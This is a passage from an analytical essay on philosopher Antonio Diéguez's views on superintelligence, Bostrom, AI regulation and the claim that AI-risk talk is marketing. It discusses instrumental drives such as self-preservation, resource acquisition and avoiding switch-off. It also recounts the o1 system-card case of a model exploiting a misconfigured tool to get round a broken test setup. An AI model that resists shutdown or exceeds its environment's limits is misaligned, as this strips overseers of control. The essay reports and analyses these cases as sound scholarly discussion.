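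Benthall also argues that a machine cannot keep improving its predictions just by rewriting its own software. Once its calculations are perfectly accurate and run as fast as the hardware allows, it needs better hardware and data to improve further, and it must get these from the outside world. This is true, but it doesn't show how far today's machines are from those limits. Bostrom had imagined a machine of roughly human ability that had read very little and could then master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. That jump is no longer possible in the same form, because developers already train their models on much of the internet.

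Diéguez describes the cycle of machines designing better machines but makes none of these points about diminishing returns. Instead, he questions whether growing computing power will produce a machine able to start the cycle. His remark about intelligence bears on the formula, though he never applies it there. Exponential growth in I is linear growth in the logarithm of I, so the shape of the curve depends on the unit of measurement, and Bostrom doesn't supply one. Chalmers accepts that his argument fails on some scales, and asks for a scale that fits our ordinary judgments of intelligence.

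Much also depends on when a system begins to do most of the work of improving itself, which Bostrom calls the crossover. In one of his examples, a system's capability doubles every 18 months while people do the work, and the difficulty of improving it falls in inverse proportion to its intelligence. Once it reaches the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months it is a thousand times as capable. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration and says it is still unclear how the difficulty would really change.

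### Diéguez on Bostrom

Diéguez thinks Bostrom makes a better case than Kurzweil. He finds *Superintelligence* more realistic and less enthusiastic, and praises Bostrom for admitting that a superintelligence would threaten human existence and for not offering mind uploading as a way out. Diéguez is even more pessimistic than Bostrom about controlling a superintelligence. Bostrom examines many ways to keep one from acting against human interests, and Diéguez's impression is that none would really work.

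The only remaining hope would be a machine that had made human interests its own, but Diéguez thinks Bostrom's discussion of how to achieve this shows that this hope is futile. Because a superintelligence would have a different body, history and goals from ours, and no upbringing among people, he thinks it would be too much to expect it to develop an ethics like ours. This is a good reason not to count on its doing so unaided, but a weaker reason to think that deliberate training must fail, because training could shape a machine's behaviour without giving it a human life.

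Diéguez mainly criticizes Bostrom for being convinced, like Kurzweil, that superintelligence will come fairly soon and suddenly. He says that both rely more on visions of the future than on real data. He argues that superintelligence might be too difficult for us ever to build, even though nobody has proved it impossible.

This is unfair to Bostrom on timing. Bostrom says in his preface that his argument does not assume a big breakthrough is near, or that anyone can predict the date precisely. He thinks superintelligence is "somewhat likely" to arrive this century, "but we don't know for sure", and says the case for taking it seriously need not rest on extrapolated growth curves. Diéguez is more accurate about suddenness. Bostrom thinks a fast takeoff (hours to weeks) or a medium one is more likely than a slow one (years or decades), though he doesn't exclude a slow one.

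Bostrom and Diéguez disagree less than Diéguez suggests. Neither thinks superintelligence is guaranteed, and both think it would be very dangerous, but Diéguez considers it much less likely. He ends his essay by quoting the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who calls true AI logically possible but utterly implausible because we have no idea how to begin building it. Engineers have since found a way to build general-purpose systems, so this reason for doubt is now much weaker.

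### The indifferent machine

In the same essay, Diéguez accepts an argument that poses a problem for his 2001 article. Using the well-known example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, he says it could destroy us through indifference, without hating us.

In 2001 he had argued that robots very different from people would have different needs and so would not compete with us. But a paperclip machine, which has almost nothing in common with a human being, still needs metal, energy and space for its factories. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally that a system will usually do better at any goal with more resources, and that it cannot pursue the goal once someone has switched it off. Bostrom similarly lists self-preservation and acquiring resources among the aims that would serve almost any final goal.

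This also answers Diéguez's doubt that a machine would ever want to go on existing. A goal that it could not achieve if it were gone would give it a reason to, even without a survival instinct. The argument has limits, since a machine with a modest goal might not find more resources worth the trouble, and its designers might succeed in making it accept being switched off. But people would not be safe just because a machine's needs differed from theirs.

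Diéguez still makes the older argument in the 2017 book, where, according to Gutierro Carrasco, he imagines robots that might not even notice we exist because their world would be entirely foreign to ours. The objection about land and energy applies to these robots too.

Unless we can find ways to prevent such disasters, Diéguez wants developers to abandon general AI for good and build only systems for specific tasks. He calls general AI both the least certain project in AI and the most threatening. Gutierro Carrasco finds the same proposal in the book, along with a call for a mature ethics of technology to guide controls on AI research. The proposal fits Diéguez's long-standing view that societies can refuse a technology.

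The essay doesn't explain how to make rival countries keep to such a decision. Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent AI of human level or above. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then build it first.

It has also proved hard to tell in advance whether a task is specific or general. Predicting text, the first stage of a language model's training, looks like a very specific task, but to do it well across millions of subjects, the model has to learn something about nearly all of them. A rule that allowed only systems built for one task might therefore have allowed language models. To work as Diéguez intended, the rule would have to limit what a system can do, whatever task it was built for.

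## 2022–2026: his position after the arrival of generative AI

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Diéguez has written less about what a superintelligence might do to us and more about the companies that want to build one. This shift is already visible at the end of *The Singularity, Superintelligent Machines, and Mind Uploading* (2023), a chapter he wrote with the philosopher Pablo García-Barranquero. Judging by the abstract, most of the chapter covers familiar ground. They ask what a general superintelligence would be and whether it would work with people or against them, review criticisms of the singularity, and call mind uploading a very remote possibility. They conclude that AI needs governance, so that critical decisions do not fall to automated systems "or those who create them". This adds a concern about the machines' makers to the worry Diéguez had in 2001 that people were handing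 decisions to machines.

His next book, *Pensar la tecnología* (2024), is a philosophical guide to current technological development. In 2025 and 2026, he set out his views on AI companies in an interview and several magazine essays.

### Regulation

Eva Catalán of the magazine *Telos* interviewed Diéguez in November 2025 for *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*. He said that if governments don't regulate AI, executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk will decide how it develops, and therefore what the economy will look like in the coming years. He used the political theorist Langdon Winner's phrase "technological somnambulism" to describe a society that leaves such decisions to an elite.

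Diéguez calls AI very beneficial, for example in medicine, and is open to gene editing and longer lives if they are safe and ethically acceptable. He objects to harms that technology companies already cause. They invade people's privacy and train language models on copyrighted work, whose authors then lose jobs to the same models. He also thinks nobody should rely on executives' promises, because executives need to keep investors interested. When exaggerated promises fail, people may conclude that science itself is failing.

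Diéguez calls the European Union's AI law a model and much of the criticism of it unfair. He answers those who say regulation harms progress by arguing that governments already regulate every powerful technology. He says that aviation, cars and medicines all have very strict rules and have benefited from them, and he asks why AI should be the exception.

This is a good answer to the claim that strict rules always hold a technology back, but it doesn't show that AI would be as easy to regulate as aviation. Engineers can test a wing by bending it until it breaks, and investigators have learned from a century of crashes. Nobody has an equally reliable test of what an AI model will do, and regulators cannot learn from a disaster if it kills everyone.

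The European law also addresses one of the fears that Diéguez distrusts. It bans a few uses of AI and puts duties on high-risk ones, such as sorting job applicants, but it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks" too. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of human control among these. Someone who considers the law an example to follow therefore has some reason to think that fear of losing control is more than marketing.

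The EU has since amended the law to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Diéguez said Donald Trump's election victory had halted regulation in the United States.

### The crisis of desires

Diéguez's second reason for wanting public control of AI comes from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. In *Meditación de la técnica*, a set of lectures from the 1930s, Ortega argued that human technology is distinctive because it serves needs beyond survival, such as hearing music or reading a book, that make a life properly human. In his view, people have to invent the lives they want to lead, as if they were their own novelists, and technology helps them live those lives.

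On this view, desires have to come before technology. Ortega thought modern technology had become so powerful that people no longer knew what to want from it, and he called this a crisis of desires. Diéguez told Catalán that AI has put us in the same position, because it advances so fast that we aren't sure which needs or desires it should meet. In his essay *El apocalipsis* (*Letras Libres*, February 2026), he describes the crisis as a neglect of ends and asks why companies put so much effort into being first to build a general AI.

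The question is fair, but people often discover the uses of a general-purpose technology only after they have it. Few buyers of the first computers wanted them for writing letters. The companies also have their own goals, including profit. Diéguez's other complaint, that a few people's wishes count for much more than everyone else's, may describe the problem better than the claim that nobody knows what to want from AI.

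Diéguez gives little credit to Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book on a similar problem. Bostrom imagines that the development of AI has gone well and that machines can do everything better than people do. He asks what would still give a human life purpose when no one's effort is needed for anything. This is an extreme version of Ortega's question about what people should want when technology can do almost anything.

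Diéguez sees the book mainly as a change in Bostrom's position. He told Catalán that Bostrom first argued a superintelligence would be practically impossible to control and would probably lead to our extinction, and now promises a kind of paradise on Earth. In *El apocalipsis* he says that Bostrom is moving toward the extreme optimism of the investor Marc Andreessen after having terrified his readers.

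The two books don't contradict each other, though they differ greatly in mood. *Superintelligence* is about what will probably happen if people fail to make the machine share their aims, and *Deep Utopia* is about what would happen if they succeeded. Diéguez includes that condition in his own summary for Catalán. Bostrom already held in the earlier book that the benefits of success would be enormous. Andreessen, by contrast, opposes slowing AI down at all.

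Diéguez has changed his tone about Bostrom too. In 2016 he praised *Superintelligence* for its realism and was even more pessimistic than Bostrom about controlling such a machine. Ten years later he calls its analysis "supposedly definitive". He may still think that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable if anyone built one, while doubting that anyone will. But he doesn't mention in the essay or the interview that in 2016 he shared the fear he now describes as Bostrom's.

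### Fear as marketing

*El apocalipsis* returns to the technological millenarianism of his 2001 article. Diéguez thinks the belief is old, and traces it through nineteenth-century Russian cosmism and Moravec, but he now finds it among people with far more money and influence. Some of them have bought luxurious refuges from the collapse they expect, and fortified mansions in New Zealand are popular.

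They also offer a form of salvation. He describes a 2025 party, reported in *Wired*, at a San Francisco mansion where guests discussed what should follow humanity. One guest, the philosopher Michael Edward Johnson, proposed building a superintelligence that could learn to do good by itself. Diéguez asks why we should care whether whatever exists after us shares our idea of goodness. He had much the same objection to Moravec's "mind children".

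Diéguez mainly argues in the essay that this talk helps the companies. In his reconstruction, they claim that an uncontrolled superintelligence might destroy humanity, while one aligned with our interests would save it. They add that only they know how to build the aligned kind and that regulation would make them too slow and timid to do it, so governments should leave them alone.

Diéguez suspects that the executives' rhetoric is a marketing strategy. To support this, he asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether they were sincere. It replied that many might be truly frightened, but that the rhetoric was also a powerful marketing tool for justifying projects, influencing politics and attracting capital. Diéguez calls this a good answer, but it is very weak evidence, because chatbots learn from what people have written, including a great deal of suspicion of Silicon Valley.

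His most recent essay on the subject, *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles*, appeared in *Letras Libres* on September 14, 2026. The magazine's blunt one-line summary of the thesis is that the real danger is the elite that controls AI, and that this elite stirs up fear of the apocalypse so it can act without regulation.

Others on the left make a slightly different charge. *The Thin Line*, an essay on "the smokescreen of the apocalypse", argues that Silicon Valley's leaders use such stories to justify monopolistic control. A company could also pursue that control by welcoming regulation that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. So evidence that a company wants regulation counts against Diéguez's version of the argument but not against this one.

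### How good is the marketing argument?

Diéguez accepted in 2001 that the motive behind a warning doesn't make it false. He suspected that dramatic forecasts about robots helped to attract research money, but said that they deserved an answer anyway.

What a motive can do is make the warning weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. If a company would warn of it whether or not it was real, the warning should leave that figure at 10%. If the company would give the warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, Bayes' theorem raises the figure to

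(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 25%.

So the marketing argument is a reason to ignore what companies say about the danger, but it is a reason to think the danger smaller than one did before hearing them only if companies are more likely to give warnings when there is nothing to fear.

Some of the people who give the warning have no model to sell. Diéguez mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a worldwide halt. He says Yudkowsky is known for calling in 2023 for the big AI laboratories to close and for suggesting that those that refused should be bombed. (In *Time*, Yudkowsky actually proposed an international ban on large training runs, which countries would enforce by airstrike if a rogue data center broke it.) A halt would end the leading companies' main business, so it is hard to see Yudkowsky and Soares as part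 of those companies' marketing, and Diéguez doesn't explain how they fit.

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, is an even more awkward example. Diéguez reports that Thiel expects an Antichrist who will use fear of technology to regulate it and unite the nations under a world government. Thiel opposes regulation, but he thinks fear leads to more of it. Andreessen also opposes regulation, and he dismisses the fear altogether.

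Diéguez is right that there is strong resistance to regulating AI in the United States, but much of it, including official resistance, comes from people who reject the apocalyptic story. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. The next month Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

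Company lobbying also supports his view. In May 2023 Altman signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The next month Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI law. In a 2022 paper, the company had argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a network of political funds with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules.

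This shows that companies that warn of danger in public may resist rules in private. It doesn't quite show that they use those warnings to escape the rules, since OpenAI told the Europeans that its product was fairly safe. When OpenAI asked the White House in 2025 for relief from state AI laws, its main argument was competition with China.

Anthropic comes closest to the reasoning Diéguez describes. The company says that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, and that if it is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. This is a more respectable version of the excuse Diéguez rejected in 2001, that if we do not do it, worse people will. It gives Anthropic a reason to keep building but does not justify exempting the company from rules.

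Events in September 2026 made the argument harder to judge. The day after Diéguez's essay appeared, Qué!'s *Por qué los dueños de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had called, almost at the same time, for AI development to slow down. Executives who want to develop AI quickly and without interference do not usually ask for a slowdown. But El Salto's *El cártel del miedo y cómo Pedro Sánchez compró el pánico* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted an exemption from antitrust law, and accuses them of profiting from a danger they create.

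The request for an exemption is consistent with both readings. Competition law can punish rivals who agree to hold back their products, so companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together might need the same exemption as companies that wanted a cartel. A better test of their motives would be whether they accept binding limits that someone else enforces.

Even if the warnings are marketing, they are a strange way to win over the public. In *El robot del fin del mundo*, the political commentator Roger Senserrich (2026) imagines a company offering a city a reactor that would provide clean, almost free energy but have a 10% chance, over the next decade, of vaporizing everything within 50 kilometers. Most voters would object, and if construction began, people would flee. Senserrich thinks the leading AI companies are now telling us roughly the same thing. Their warnings might convince investors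 that AI is extremely powerful, but companies cannot easily keep them from voters, who would take them to mean that it is extremely dangerous.

There is also evidence beyond executives' speeches. In some tests, models have worked around obstacles in ways nobody intended. OpenAI described one case in the September 2024 system card (a safety report) for its o1 model. Testers had asked the model to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program failed to start. The model found a badly configured tool that controlled the test machine, used it to launch a new copy of the program, and read the text. Though far from an apocalypse, this is a small example of what the warnings are about, a system pursuing its goal by a route its makers had not foreseen.

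Some insiders have also given the warning against their employers' wishes. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks included a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction, and that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The second point is close to Diéguez's own, but the signatories did not think it made the danger less real. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that spring because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached general AI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk them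 makes it unlikely that he was exaggerating AI's power to help sell it, as a skeptic might suspect of people who build AI.

The lobbying record supports the marketing argument as a reason not to take a chief executive's word for anything, but the argument is much weaker as an explanation of why people fear superintelligence.

### Restraining Silicon Valley

Diéguez's practical conclusion doesn't depend on the marketing argument. In *El apocalipsis* he writes that AI is too important to leave to Silicon Valley's executives, who distrust democracy. Following a book by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he says that society must restrain Silicon Valley, which is "more urgent and easier" than restraining AI itself. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar call for restraint of AI itself in *The Coming Wave* (2023).

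He gives few reasons why it would be easier, but there are some. Only a few companies can afford to train the most powerful models, and their offices, bank accounts and data centers are all subject to court orders. A model that anyone can download, however, is much harder to recall.

The two tasks also overlap, because limiting what companies may train or release also limits AI. Someone who fears superintelligence might therefore support the same law as someone who fears Altman.

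Restraining Silicon Valley, however, would not restrain developers in other countries. Diéguez left this problem of rivals unanswered in 2001 and 2016. He now begins to address it by asking whether general AI is so decisive for world politics that it justifies the huge amounts of energy it needs. If it isn't, countries have less reason to race to build it. But he doesn't answer the question, and governments will keep racing as long as they believe general AI is that decisive.

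He admits that controlling technology and reducing the companies' political power would be difficult but not impossible. He adds that good laws, schools and institutions are also technologies and have done as much for human welfare as machines have.

### General AI and human knowledge

Diéguez has not publicly revised what he said in 2016 about AI's abilities. In the interview and the February essay, he neither defends nor withdraws his description of AI as narrow, and he does not repeat his proposal to abandon general AI. He told Catalán that the aim is not to do away with these technologies.

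He still asks whether general AI is feasible. In *El apocalipsis* he defines it as an AI able to understand the world at least as well as a human does. This is a different standard from being able to handle many kinds of problem, which today's models largely can. A philosopher could accept that a model writes good software and proves theorems, and still deny that it understands anything.

The danger from AI depends much less on understanding. Diéguez himself cites Suleyman and Bhaskar's point that a system short of superintelligence could cause a disaster by helping someone make a biological weapon. He also considers nuclear war and runaway climate change more likely than an AI apocalypse. He gives no probabilities, and he dismisses the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of the risk from AI this century as the product of outlandish calculations.

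In August 2026 Diéguez turned to a danger that would come from AI working well. *¿Transformará la IA en el futuro la mente humana?*, his essay for the magazine *Jot Down*, opens with a working paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. They use a mathematical model to study what happens when people let AI agents make their routine decisions.

When people learn about particular cases, they normally also pick up general knowledge that they can share. If an AI answers each particular problem very accurately, they have less reason to look for the general explanation. Individual decisions improve for a while, but shared knowledge shrinks, and so does the supply of human-made data that developers need to train AI. In the worst case, which the economists call "knowledge collapse", all human knowledge eventually disappears.

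A much simpler model than theirs shows how a modest change can have this effect. Suppose that a society loses 5% of its general knowledge every year, as people die and facts go out of date, and that its existing knowledge helps people discover another 6%. Knowledge then grows by 1% a year. If AI reduces people's efforts to learn by a third, they discover only 4%, and knowledge shrinks by 1% a year, halving in about 69 years and continuing to fall toward zero.

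Diéguez calls the idea disturbing and notes that the paper has not been peer-reviewed. The idea is a more precise version of his 2001 worry that people were becoming dependent on machines. The result assumes that AI discovers no general knowledge of its own, or that people don't absorb what it discovers. It also depends on what people do with the time AI saves them, since some may use that time to learn something else.
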